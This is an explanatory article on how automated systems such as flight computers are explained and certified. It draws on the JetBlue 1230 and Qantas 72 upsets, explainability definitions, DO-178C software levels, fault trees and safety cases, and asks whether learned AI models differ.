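# How complex automated systems are explained, and whether AI is different

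## What does it mean to explain an automated system?

Explaining an automated system means giving someone the information they need to understand what the system did or how it works. Automated systems fly aircraft, control refineries and power grids, trade shares and score credit applications. The people who run them have long had to account for unexpected behaviour, which they do in maintenance records, alarm logs, accident reports and letters to refused borrowers. Explainability research, the study of how to make automated systems understandable to people, is younger and deals mostly with artificial intelligence (AI). *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (Dominik and Drechsler, 2026) calls AI the field's most prominent area of application so far, but also lists work on ordinary software, computer hardware and machines that combine software with moving parts.

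### One event and the people who asked about it

On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark as JetBlue flight 1230 pitched nose-down at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather. The autopilot stayed on and levelled the aircraft within about five seconds. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but people and a service cart hit the ceiling. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) records, lists minor injuries to four flight attendants and 18 passengers. The nose-down command came from the two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move control surfaces on the wings and tail.

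The pilots had to know at once whether the autopilot still had control and whether they could safely go on to Newark. A fault line such as "F/CTL ELAC 2 PITCH FAULT" gives them much of that information by naming the unit and the function that failed. A crew in flight could do little with the reason for the failure. The line opens the airline's maintenance entry, as quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* (2026).

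JetBlue's technicians used the flight data recorder to trace the fault to ELAC 2, replaced the unit and recorded that the system passed its test. That put one aircraft back in service, but a software engineer has to know what is wrong with every unit of the same type. Airbus provided that information on 28 November, when it said that ELAC B hardware with software version L104 was vulnerable to solar flares and that operators should go back to version L103+.

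*The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall* (Wise, 2026) describes how the NTSB's investigators reconstructed the sequence of events and excluded alternative causes. The recorder showed that the elevator, the control surface on the tail, had moved in a way that matched the forces on the passengers, so air currents had not pushed the aircraft down. The autopilot had been flying, so the pilots had not caused the drop, and the sensors showed no defect. Wise attributes the drop to a cosmic ray that flipped a single bit in the flight computer's memory, so that the computer calculated from a false value. This is more definite than the NTSB's preliminary report, which mentions only "a concern with ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor". Airbus referred to radiation from the sun, whereas Wise says the particle came from an exploding star. The NTSB had not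 yet issued a final report when Wise wrote.

Regulators had to decide which aircraft were at risk, how bad the next event might be and what to order without waiting for a full explanation. *AD 2026-0134* (2026), a directive to operators from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes the worst case as an elevator movement that overstresses the aircraft's structure, and treats the malfunctioning ELAC as a "possible contributing factor". The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took the same approach in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), which requires the affected computers to be replaced or modified. Both agencies had issued emergency orders on 28 November, two months before the NTSB published even its preliminary report.

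Terrica Turner, a passenger whose head struck the panel above her seat, told Wise that she "never received any explanation at all". She had assumed the cause was turbulence. Airbus said publicly that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls", according to AirInsight. A lay reader can follow that explanation, but by Turner's account nobody passed it on to her, and JetBlue says it cannot speculate about the cause before the final report.

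Passengers who want compensation also ask who was at fault. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, the plaintiffs allege that JetBlue knew of a recurring problem when control passes from one ELAC to the other. Their lawyers add that French experts pointed to such a switchover and did not list solar radiation as a likely cause. The French investigation bureau's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* does mention a switchover, but labels its two-sentence account as preliminary data from the American notification. A switchover also does not rule out radiation, since in Wise's version the second computer took over because the first had gone wrong. The NTSB will not settle who was at fault, because it does not assign blame. The Independent's *Three flight attendants injured after missed turbulence warning,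 report says* notes this about another accident, and adds that litigants cannot use the Board's reports as evidence in suits for damages.

### The parts of an explanation

Requirements engineers, who work out what software must do before anyone builds it, have terms for these differences. The explanandum is the thing to be explained, and the addressee is the person who is to understand it. *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019) treats explainability as a quality that a customer can demand of a system, like reliability. Under its definition, information explains an explanandum to a target group if any representative member who processes the information in a given context comes to understand the explanandum in some stated respect. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares this definition with three others. One leaves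 out the context, another requires only that the information contribute to understanding, because explaining usually takes several exchanges, and a third adds a goal, such as trust in the machine or fewer delays. The paper combines them by defining an explanation as information that contributes to a representative addressee's understanding of an explanandum, in a context and for a goal.

On flight 1230 all four parts varied. For the technicians, the thing to be explained was one faulty box. For the regulators it was a weakness across some 6,000 aircraft, and for the plaintiffs it is the conduct of companies. The time available to take in an explanation ranged from moments for the crew to months so far for the investigators.

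The form of an explanation also depends on who it is for. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) gives the example of a navigation device that sends a driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction because it has received a radio message about an accident. The message log would tell an engineer why the route changed, but most drivers could not read it, and a symbol on the map would give them the same information more clearly. A made-up story about roadworks might satisfy the driver equally well, so Bohlender and Köhl distinguish real understanding from the feeling of it. Researchers use the related term "faithfulness" for how closely an explanation matches the process that produced the behaviour. Bohlender and Köhl also warn that a successful repair does not prove understanding. An engineer can apply a fix that someone gives her without understanding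 the fault, much as airlines could reinstall the older ELAC software while the cause was still under investigation.

Leue and colleagues end with a stricter definition, under which information counts as an explanation only if it is provably correct and measurably helps the addressee. Hardly any statement about flight 1230 would meet it. They concede that models of a system's surroundings always involve some idealisation, and a particle from space is part of those surroundings. The stricter wording makes sense as a requirement for machines that explain themselves, but as a definition it excludes most of what accident investigators write.

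None of these definitions depends on AI. Leue and colleagues took some of their vocabulary from AI research but deliberately widened it to cover any software-intensive system. Their running example is a coffee machine. Bohlender and Köhl count a printed manual as an explanation and allow an explanation to come from a human expert.

Opacity, the lack of such understanding, also depends on the person. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition: a process is opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that matter. Greif points out that people differ both in what they know and in what matters to them, and that there is often no common standard for what matters. A fault code can therefore be clear to a mechanic but opaque to a passenger, and a mechanic who knows everything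 needed to change the box may know little that is relevant to a lawsuit.

### Single events, general behaviour and justification

Dominik and Drechsler use the usual terms "local" and "global" for two kinds of explanation. A local explanation accounts for one specific event ("Why did the nose drop over the Gulf?"), while a global explanation accounts for the system's behaviour in general ("How does the ELAC control the elevator?"). For local questions, they draw on an old philosophical idea that one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. A counterfactual test checks this by asking whether the outcome would still have occurred with one factor absent. An explanation gives its recipient the information needed to establish such a connection.

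One method explains a system from its specification, the written statement of what the system must do. Developers describe the wanted behaviour in scenarios, each with a starting state, a trigger and an outcome. If someone asks why adding 5 and 10 gives 15, the answer comes from the scenario for addition. The method needs no AI and suits people who are learning a system or extending it. It is less useful when the system departs from its specification, because the scenario then describes what should have happened.

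To explain a command is to identify what caused it, whereas to justify it is to show that it was right by some standard, such as a specification or a law. Airliners have protections that push the nose down when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. This behaviour is justified in general because the wing may otherwise stop producing lift. On Wise's account, however, the computer on flight 1230 issued such a command because of a false value, which explains the command but does not justify it. Conversely, the driver's odd route may be justified because it is the fastest, even though the driver does not know how the device chose it.

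### Creel's three kinds of transparency

Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a computer system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the rules by which the whole system turns an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm, including how the parts of the code work together. Run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data used. In one of Creel's examples of a run-level problem, which resembles flight 1230, cosmic rays flip bits in balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt their data. A scientist who studied only the algorithm or the code would have trouble discovering this.

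Creel holds that each of the three can occur without the others. A heating controller with a few dozen lines of code can be used to test this claim. According to its manual, the heating turns on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C. Years ago, a technician with an erratic sensor told nobody about a patch he added, which makes the controller discard any reading more than 5 degrees away from the last one it accepted. One winter night a window blows open, and the room falls from 20 to 13 degrees between two readings. The controller discards the 13 and then the 11 that follows, and keeps using 20, so the heating stays off all night.

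An owner who has read only the manual has none of the three kinds of knowledge, because the rule he knows is not the rule the controller follows. A tester may work out the full rule, including the patch, by feeding the controller many sequences of readings and watching the switch. She then has functional transparency, but she has never seen the code and could not say where to repair it. Without a record of the night, she also does not know why the room was cold. A caretaker with a log of that night's readings, memory contents and switch positions has run transparency. He can see that the sensor gave 13 and 11 while the stored value stayed at 20, but he may still know neither the general rule nor the code behind it.

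Structural transparency on its own is harder to find in so small a program. A contractor might map the routine that reads the sensor, the patch that overrides it and the routine that works the switch, and miss that together they can leave the controller stuck on an old temperature. She would soon notice this in a few dozen lines of code, but might not in a few million. Creel's argument is strongest for programs of that larger size, where people can follow each step and still fail to see how the steps combine. A full account of the cold night needs all three kinds of knowledge. It also passes the counterfactual test twice, because it shows that the heating would have come on at 13 degrees without the patch, and that the patch would have done no harm with the window shut.

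Climate models contain many such patches. Modellers build the models from sub-models of the atmosphere, oceans, clouds, ice and vegetation, and adjust the whole each time they add a part. Many of the adjustments are kludges, local fixes that make the program work but have no basis in theory. Creel takes the example from the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, who argued in 2010 that for some complex models no method can reveal how much each sub-model contributes to the successes and failures of the whole. In Creel's terms, the kludges obstruct functional transparency, because the model may still appear to have a tidy algorithm after the fixes have changed the one it follows. Although people wrote these programs, even skilled people with full access to the code cannot say exactly what algorithm they follow.

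Plain mistakes can go undetected in the same way. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, implemented one model with two standard software packages and compared the results. The comparison exposed coding errors that nobody in the field had noticed.

Humphreys concluded that, because some opacity is unavoidable, scientists should stop insisting on transparency and instead improve their models by trial and error. Creel replies that partial knowledge is still worth having. Someone who will never understand the whole algorithm may still be able to get a record of a particular run, which may be all they need for the task.

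### Conventional systems and learned models

The flight computer, the heating controller and the climate model are conventional systems, which means people wrote their behaviour down as rules, equations or program code. A learned model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that a computer has adjusted using data rather than a person writing them by hand.

The best-known learned models are neural networks. A neural network consists of many small units, or "neurons", usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result that depends on the sum. In the perceptron, an early and simple form, the output is one if the sum exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise. Training sets the weights. A training program typically runs the network on examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one,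 adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. A language model is a neural network that developers train on text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It produces an answer by adding one predicted word or fragment after another.

Suppose the makers of the heating controller had instead trained a neural network on a year of temperatures and the times when residents turned the heating on and off. The network might behave much like the written rule, but it would have no line containing the figure 19 and no condition that a technician could delete. Creel distinguishes the algorithm that guides the learning, which people wrote and can know well, from the one that the learning produces, which is harder to know. In a smaller network, an engineer who has the weights and an input can trace every unit's response through to the output, but she does not learn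 from this why the network classifies as it does or how much each unit contributed. A map of the parts helps with large conventional programs, but it is not enough when the parts are thousands of tiny sums. Researchers disagree about whether this is a new kind of problem or a severe case of the one that climate modellers already had.

The word "AI" has also covered expert systems, which apply rules that people wrote by hand, so it does not mark the boundary. A learned model also still runs inside ordinary code on ordinary chips. Wise cites a study in which the average graphics processor, the kind of chip used to train and run most large neural networks, had one flipped bit every 3.2 years.

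## What do engineers record in advance so that a system can be explained?

Most of what people learned about flight 1230 depended on the fault messages, software version labels and flight data recorder that engineers had prepared before takeoff.

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that the simplest way to understand a technology is to learn what its designers wanted it to do, how they made it do that, and why they did not choose another way. Requirements, design documents and tests hold much of this information. Kroll thinks these records give a more robust understanding than a separate explanation of each output, though the two can support each other. Aviation is a good test of this view because its engineers must document so much.

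### One requirement, from aircraft to processor

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which a joint committee of the US body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) calls it an acceptable way, but not the only way, to show that software meets the airworthiness rules. The standard sets objectives and lets developers propose how to meet them. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft. At Level A that effect is catastrophic, while Level E software has no effect on safety and no objectives to meet.

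A flight guidance system shows how the standard works. The system compares what the aircraft is doing with what the crew has selected, and calculates the pitch and roll the autopilot should aim for. Cofer and Miller's *DO-333 Case Studies* uses a version with two channels, left and right, to demonstrate mathematical methods of checking software. Suppose the left channel is guiding the aircraft and stops receiving valid airspeed and altitude data. An invented requirement for this situation might pass through the following documents.

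| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The aircraft must not lose guidance because one side has lost its air data. |
| High-level requirement | If the guiding side has had no valid air data for half a second and the other side's data are valid, guidance passes to the other side. |
| Low-level requirement | Check the data 20 times a second. Add one to a counter if they are invalid and reset it to zero if they are valid. Transfer guidance if the counter is at 10 or more and the other side's data are valid. |
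| Source code | A few lines containing the counter and one "if" statement. |
| Object code | The processor instructions that a compiler produces from those lines. |
| Tests | Ten invalid readings in a row: transfer. Nine: no transfer. Ten, with the other side's data also invalid: no transfer. |

In Wong's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski says that high-level requirements describe what the software should do at its boundaries with the rest of the system. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code directly from them. Developers give each item an identifier and record which items above and below it are linked to it. Engineers call these recorded links traceability.

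Suppose that guidance transfers from left to right during a flight and the crew cannot see why. An engineer finds that only one line of code can trigger a transfer. That line is linked to a low-level requirement, which specifies that the program waits for ten bad readings. One level up, she learns that ten readings represent half a second, and above that she finds the reason for having a transfer at all. She can now tell the crew that the system is meant to do this and under what conditions. If a colleague wants to lengthen the delay to one second, the same links show which code and tests must change. NASA's software engineering handbook calls this impact analysis, and adds that test engineers can also trace upward from a failed test to look for the cause.

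Gaps in the links are also useful. NASA warns that a missing requirement may mean the product does not do everything it should, and that an extra one may add features nobody needs. Suppose the programmer makes the counter stop at 255, because a one-byte counter would otherwise go back to zero. Nothing in the higher documents requires this. DO-178C calls such an addition a derived requirement, and developers must report it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. The patch in the heating controller would have been hard to keep secret under this rule, because a reviewer would have found code that was not linked to any requirement.

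In Creel's terms, the links give an engineer functional and structural transparency but not run transparency, so she cannot learn from them whether the left side's data really were invalid on that flight. She may also follow them to the half-second figure without learning why anyone chose it. She could not trace a learned model's weights this way, because nobody wrote them to satisfy a low-level requirement. Standards for learned components therefore need a substitute for these links.

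### What the highest level demands

*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, sets out what each level adds to the one below. At Level D, developers must show that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, and that the object code satisfies the high-level requirements and copes with abnormal inputs. Level C adds the low-level requirements and the source code. At Level B, someone other than the author must carry out many of the checks. Level A requires this independence for more of the checks and brings the total to 71 objectives, according to Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools.

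The levels also differ in how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. Engineers first write tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the program those tests run. According to an FAA report, this measures how complete the tests are and helps to show that the software has no unintended functions. For the "if" statement in the example, Level C requires only that the tests run each line, so the test with ten bad readings is enough. Level B also requires each decision to come out both true and false, so engineers must add the test with nine.

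Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, so the tests must show each condition changing the outcome on its own. The decision here has two conditions, and the first two tests vary only the counter, so the third test, in which the other side's data are also invalid, is necessary. Without it, a team could still reach full coverage at Level B but not at Level A. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* notes that Level A also requires a check of the object code, because a compiler can add instructions that don't correspond to any line of the source.

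Holloway and Graydon found that the only difference between Level B and Level A is that Level A requires developers to have better grounds for the same claims about what the software does. An engineer explaining Level A software therefore has much the same kinds of documents as at Level B, but more reason to believe them.

### Listing failures before they happen

Failure mode and effects analysis starts with a system's components. Engineers list the ways each one could fail and record what each failure would do to the system, how serious that would be and how anyone would notice. An airspeed sensor might send nothing, freeze at its last value, or drift to a wrong but believable one. In the guidance example, a silent sensor would trigger a transfer after half a second. A frozen one might pass every validity check, so the left side would keep guiding the aircraft using an old airspeed. Finding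 this in the analysis gives the designers a reason to compare the sensor with others.

After a fault, a mechanic can use the same list in reverse, working from a symptom to the failures that could have caused it. The list covers combinations of failures less well, because the analysis normally considers one failure at a time. It also omits failures that nobody thought of.

A fault tree records which combinations of faults could cause an undesired event. An engineer picks the event and works down to the faults that could bring it about. The *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, which Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) wrote for NASA, includes human and software errors among these faults as well as broken hardware. The engineer joins faults with an "or" gate if any one of them would be enough, and with an "and" gate if all of them must occur together.

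Take three airspeed sensors and a voter that accepts a value when at least two of them agree. The undesired event is the loss of a reliable airspeed, which happens if two sensors fail in the same hour. Each sensor fails with a probability of 0.0001 per hour, and mechanics replace a failed one before the next hour begins. If the failures are independent, the probability that a particular pair fails is

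0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001, or 1 in 100 million.

Three pairs can fail, so the total probability is about 3 in 100 million. This overcounts the case where all three sensors fail, but the probability of that is only one in a trillion.

The sensors may not fail independently, however. Ice can block all three, or a technician can calibrate them all wrongly. The usual simple treatment is the beta factor model, which assigns a fixed share of failures to a common cause. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* states its main assumption, that a common cause makes every component in the group fail at once. If the share is 1%, the probability of losing all three sensors together is

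0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million.

That is more than thirty times the risk from independent failures. If an engineer knows only that the airspeed was lost, there is about a 97% chance on these figures that a common cause was responsible, so she should look first for something the sensors share. Designers can use the same figures to compare improvements. Adding a fourth sensor with the same weakness would not reduce the 1 in a million risk from common causes. Reducing the common share to 0.1%, perhaps by using sensors of different types, would lower the total risk to about 1.3 in 10 million.

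The result depends heavily on the share of failures that have a common cause, which is hard to know. With these sensors, common causes make the system fail more often than independent failures do once they account for more than about 0.03% of all sensor failures. In an example from ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method*, the share for a pair of computer disks is 8%, because 8 of every 100 disk failures came from overheating that destroyed both. In the three-sensor tree, 8% would mean 8 failures in a million. Jones (2025), an engineer at NASA, cautions that external events and shared vulnerabilities can still cause common failures. Identical software is one such vulnerability. In Britain's air traffic failure of August 2023, the backup stopped on the same flight plan as the main system.

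### Safety cases

Engineers can also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It addresses whether the risks are acceptable, which a fault tree alone does not show. Holloway and Graydon distinguish a safety case's conclusions, its evidence, the reasoning that connects them, its context and its assumptions. A case for the guidance system might conclude that the system is safe for passenger flights because the design deals with every identified hazard, with fault trees and test results as evidence. The argument would assume that the engineers had identified every credible hazard, and after an accident an investigator could start by checking that assumption.

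DO-178C doesn't state such an argument explicitly, so Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct one. They could list what developers had to show at each level, but the standard and its supporting documents seldom explained why this was enough. The committee that wrote DO-178C had also tried to produce a full rationale. Its members agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary but disagreed, sometimes intensely, about why. Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO-178C* (2012), a presentation by an avionics manufacturer, criticizes the previous edition, DO-178B, for giving no explicit rationale for assigning more objectives to higher levels. A developer can therefore explain much about the software by citing the objectives it had to meet, but can explain little about why those objectives were chosen.

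*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* warns that if the only test is whether the evidence satisfies the standard, nobody may notice that the standard demands too little for a particular system. An explicit safety case can be tailored to the system and save unnecessary work. But the paper also reports concern about how far people can trust certification based on safety cases. That concern has some basis, because the company that writes the argument usually wants the approval.

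### Recorders, logs and version records

A flight data recorder stores a fixed list of measurements, such as altitude, airspeed and the positions of control surfaces, at set intervals. An event log adds an entry only when something happens that its designers chose to record, such as a fault or a change of mode. Configuration records show which hardware and software were installed.

DO-178C sets strict requirements for configuration records at every level from D up. Developers must label each version of each item, keep problem reports, control changes and archive old versions so that they can retrieve them. They must also control the tools they use because, as Holloway and Graydon point out, a different version of a compiler might turn the same source into slightly different object code. Without these records, an engineer could base an explanation on a version of the program that never flew.

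Designers have to choose what a log contains before they know what anyone will ask. If the guidance system logs only transfers, the log will show that guidance moved to the right side at 14:03:07, but not whether the left side's data were invalid or something had corrupted the counter. Recording the counter and the readings would settle this, but would require more storage and design work. Flight data recorders have a similar limit. They showed how the elevator on flight 1230 moved, but they do not store the contents of a flight computer's memory, where the suspected error occurred.

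Some engineers have designed software to record when its data is corrupted. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes the landing gear software of the Airbus A380, which Daniels worked on in the early 2000s. The program kept three copies of each critical value, one of them with every bit inverted. If a particle corrupted one copy, the program could detect the mismatch and restore the value from another. It also kept a count of these corruptions in memory that survives a loss of power. But a log is of little help to people who can't see it, and Daniels seems not to have seen these counts. Daniels writes that it would be interesting to know how often the corruptions occur in practice, and can only suspect that the answer is "quite often".

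Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, also offers an explanation of flight 1230, which he stresses is a guess because Airbus had released no further information. He suspects that L104, the software version that Airbus told operators to remove, introduced a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that lacked enough software protection, such as triple copies. The version records were enough to identify the suspect version and restore the older software, but outsiders would need the design documents to learn what was wrong with L104.

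Kroll suggests partly overcoming the limits of logs by building systems whose actions engineers can reproduce. If the guidance system saved all its inputs, an engineer could run the same version again and inspect values that nobody had thought to log. Kroll regards reproducibility as a design choice and calls its absence malpractice in systems that ought to have it. A replay would not repeat a bit flip caused by a particle, so if guidance stayed on the left in the replay but moved to the right during the flight, the engineer would have reason to suspect the hardware.

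### Correct software for the wrong requirement

The main criticism of this documentation is that it can show that developers followed a process without showing that the requirements were right. Rockwell Collins describes DO-178B as "primarily a quality document, not safety". Its purpose is to demonstrate that the software implements its requirements and nothing else. Holloway and Graydon note that if the requirements do not address a hazard, following the standard may well produce a correct implementation of bad requirements. On Qantas flight 72 in 2008, for instance, the flight computers' rule for filtering sensor data did not cover the pattern of false readings they received.

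Regulators put considerable trust in process. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) lets companies develop new software using the processes they set up under DO-178B if, among other conditions, those processes have no known deficiencies and have already produced certified software at the same level or higher.

Practitioners reply that DO-178C was never meant to ensure safety by itself. In a separate safety process, engineers examine the aircraft system, decide what the software must do to keep it safe, assign the software level and review the derived requirements. Practitioners argue that if this process produces a complete set of requirements, software that meets them is safe. Holloway and Graydon accept this reasoning and say that some critics seem unaware of it. It answers the charge that the standard confuses correctness with safety, but it makes the software's safety depend on work that cannot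 be checked from the software documents. Holloway and Graydon also ask whether the two processes can stay separate as software takes over more functions and becomes more closely tied to the rest of the aircraft.

Engineers can also check requirements before anyone writes code. Tribble, Miller and Lempia, working at Rockwell Collins, built a model of a flight guidance system's requirements, identified the safety properties it should have, and used formal methods to verify that the model had them. In the invented example, such a check could prove that guidance never passes to a side whose data the system has marked invalid. It would not reveal that a frozen sensor can keep sending data marked valid, unless someone had included that failure in the model.

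## How do investigators explain a software failure in an aircraft?

On 7 October 2008, a sensor unit on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, began to send false readings that it marked as valid. Two minutes later, the flight computers pushed the nose down hard enough to throw people against the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) spent more than three years finding out why, and published an unusually detailed account in *In-flight upset* (2011).

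### How an investigation works

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the rules for accident investigations in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation. The country where an accident happens leads the investigation. If the accident happens over the high seas, the country that registered the aircraft leads it. The countries of the airline, the designer and the manufacturer may each appoint a representative, who can bring advisers from the companies. For Qantas 72, the ATSB worked with the French and US investigation agencies, Airbus, Qantas, and Northrop Grumman, which made the sensor unit.

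Investigators depend on the companies for design records, source code and simulators, so much of the evidence comes from firms with an interest in the result. Airbus, for example, ran the simulations that showed how its own computers had produced the pitch-down.

Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and investigators do not apportion blame or liability. One reason is that people who expect a lawsuit or prosecution tell investigators less. Annex 13 also restricts the release of witness statements and cockpit voice recordings. The ATSB follows the same principle, but adds that a report must include enough facts to support its findings, even if some of those facts imply criticism.

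The investigators of Qantas 72 had flight data from two recorders, a list of fault messages from the aircraft's systems, and interviews with the crew. By late 2009 they also had 98 completed passenger questionnaires, according to the ATSB's interim report, *In-flight upset* (2009). The sensor unit's own fault memory should have been the most useful source, but it held no record of the relevant fault.

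### Two spikes, 1.2 seconds apart

The readings that caused the pitch-down were of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large the wing stalls, so the A330's computers lower the nose. (False readings of the same angle also set off the nose-down commands in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.)

Three sensor units each supplied the computers with an angle. For most measurements the computers used the middle one of the three values, which a single bad unit cannot distort much. Airbus made an exception for the angle of attack because sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the aircraft. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both can be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct sensor on the left. The computers therefore followed a different rule:

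1. Normally, use the average of units 1 and 2, and limit how fast the result can change.
2. If either of them differs too much from the middle value of the three, ignore both and keep using the last good result for 1.2 seconds.
3. When the 1.2 seconds are over, take the current average once, without comparing the three values or limiting the change. Then return to step 1.
4. Throughout, if any unit differs too much from the middle value for more than one second, reject its air data for the rest of the flight.

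This rule copes with a single spike, a sudden jump or a slow drift. It fails if one unit produces a spike shorter than a second, which is too brief for the computers to reject the unit, and then produces another that is present just as the 1.2 seconds run out. The ATSB's account of the first pitch-down gives roughly this sequence:

| Time since the first spike began | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Angle the computers use |
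|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spike | about 2.3° | about 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | false high value | 2.3° | 2.3° (from memory) |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° (second spike) | 2.3° | 26° |
| From about 1.6 seconds | about 2.3° | 2.3° | falls gradually from 26° |

The 26° figure is the average of 50.6° and 2.3°. The computers responded to this value by moving the elevator 10°. Stall protection supplied 4° of this, and a function that counteracts a tendency to pitch up at high speed supplied the other 6°. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but this had no effect for about two seconds. The aircraft descended 690 feet before it began to climb back. A second, weaker pitch-down came less than three minutes after the first.

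At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Twelve people were seriously injured, which makes the event an accident under Annex 13, and another 39 needed hospital treatment. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

The recorders stored only some of the sensor unit's output, so the investigators had to reconstruct the timing of the spikes. Airbus first put the recorded elevator movements into a simulator. These movements alone reproduced the aircraft's motion, which ruled out turbulence. The pilots' recorded inputs could not account for the elevator movements, so the pilots had not caused the pitch-down either. Airbus then simulated second spikes of different lengths. The simulated elevator moved as the real one had when the second spike lasted about 0.4 seconds past the end of the memory period.

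The second pitch-down was harder to reproduce and took at least four spikes, including one of 16.9°, a value that the recorder captured only later in the flight. A match in a simulator shows that a pattern of spikes could have moved the elevator, but other patterns might do so too. The fault messages from the flight also fit the reconstruction, which strengthens the case.

### How the flaw got into the design

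The A330 and its sister model, the A340, at first used the same rule as the older A320, without the 1.2-second memory. During a test flight in December 1991, the two right-hand sensors were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected the correct one on the left. Airbus added the memory as part of its solution. It chose 1.2 seconds because it considered this the longest the computers could rely on an old angle while the aircraft was manoeuvring.

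Airbus's safety assessment included a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract, and classed it as hazardous. But the only way it identified for false angles to cause this was for two units to go wrong together. Airbus told the ATSB that it had also considered spikes from a single unit and had concluded that the rule could handle them. The sensor unit's failure mode and effects analysis did not list repeated, undetected spikes. An engineer who traced the code back to its requirements could therefore have learned that the 1.2 seconds were intentional, and perhaps why Airbus chose them, without learning that they were dangerous.

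The design nevertheless met the regulations. The A330 and A340 had one such pitch-down in 28 million flight hours, and the guidance allowed a hazardous event up to once in 10 million hours. Airbus's own target was stricter, at less than once in a billion hours, and the observed rate was about 36 times that. A single event gives only a rough estimate, but Airbus's calculation had left out the way this accident happened.

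### Altitude labelled as an angle

The sensor unit sent each reading as a string of 32 binary digits, or bits. Eight of them formed a label, such as "altitude" or "angle of attack", and up to 19 gave the value. The investigators noticed that the false values showed a pattern. The angle-of-attack spikes, for instance, had only three values, and the first was 50.625°.

The aircraft was then at 37,000 feet. In binary, the largest parts of that number are 32,768 and 4,096. In an angle-of-attack reading, the bits in the same two positions stand for 45° and 5.625°, so the same bits give

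45 + 5.625 = 50.625°.

The remaining 136 feet would affect only smaller bits, which the recorder did not store for the angle of attack. The unit had apparently sent the altitude labelled as that angle. The pattern was clearest in the Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound, where 88% of the spikes exactly matched the altitude at that moment.

The investigators also worked out roughly where in the unit this had happened. Two of the spikes gave a speed of Mach 1.016, although the unit should have marked any value above 1 as invalid, so the error must have arisen after that check. The unit also uses the angle of attack to calculate altitude, but the altitude did not jump when the angle did, so the error came after the calculations too. The output circuits add a last bit that lets other systems detect damaged data. That bit was correct, so the error must have come before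 they added it. This left a few steps in the unit's processor module, where software attached labels to values and put them in a queue.

Northrop Grumman listed 24 ways labels and values could get mixed up. It excluded 19 because they would have had different effects and considered another four unlikely. The remaining one, a fault in the queue, explained many of the spikes but not the false warnings about sensor heaters or the errors in the unit's navigation data. FlightGlobal quotes the ATSB's conclusion that the problem "very likely" lay in the packaging and queuing of data, but the exact mechanism remained unknown.

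### What could have set it off

The fault continued until someone switched the unit off and on again. It occurred three times in 128 million hours of operation: in September 2006 on the same unit and aircraft later involved in flight 72, on flight 72 itself, and in December 2008 on a different unit in another Qantas A330. The ATSB assessed eight possible triggers.

| Possible trigger | Main evidence | Assessment |
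|---|---|---|
| Corrupted software | The software was intact after the flights, and technicians had reloaded it on the first unit between its two failures. | Very unlikely |
| Software bug | A bug should have affected many units, instead of one unit twice. | Very unlikely |
| Hardware fault | Tests and inspections found no damage, and the fault disappeared when the unit restarted. | Very unlikely |
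| Heat, vibration or similar stress | The units passed tests beyond the required limits, and conditions on the flights were normal. | Very unlikely |
| Interference from other aircraft systems | Measurements showed nothing unusual, but nobody could recreate the exact conditions. | Unlikely |
| Interference from phones, laptops or cargo | Investigators found no suspicious item, and devices had very little effect in tests. | Very unlikely |
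| Interference from outside the aircraft | Tests found no problem, and other systems on the aircraft worked normally. | Very unlikely |
| A high-energy particle hitting a chip | The unit had little protection, but nobody had tested the affected units for this. | Not enough evidence |

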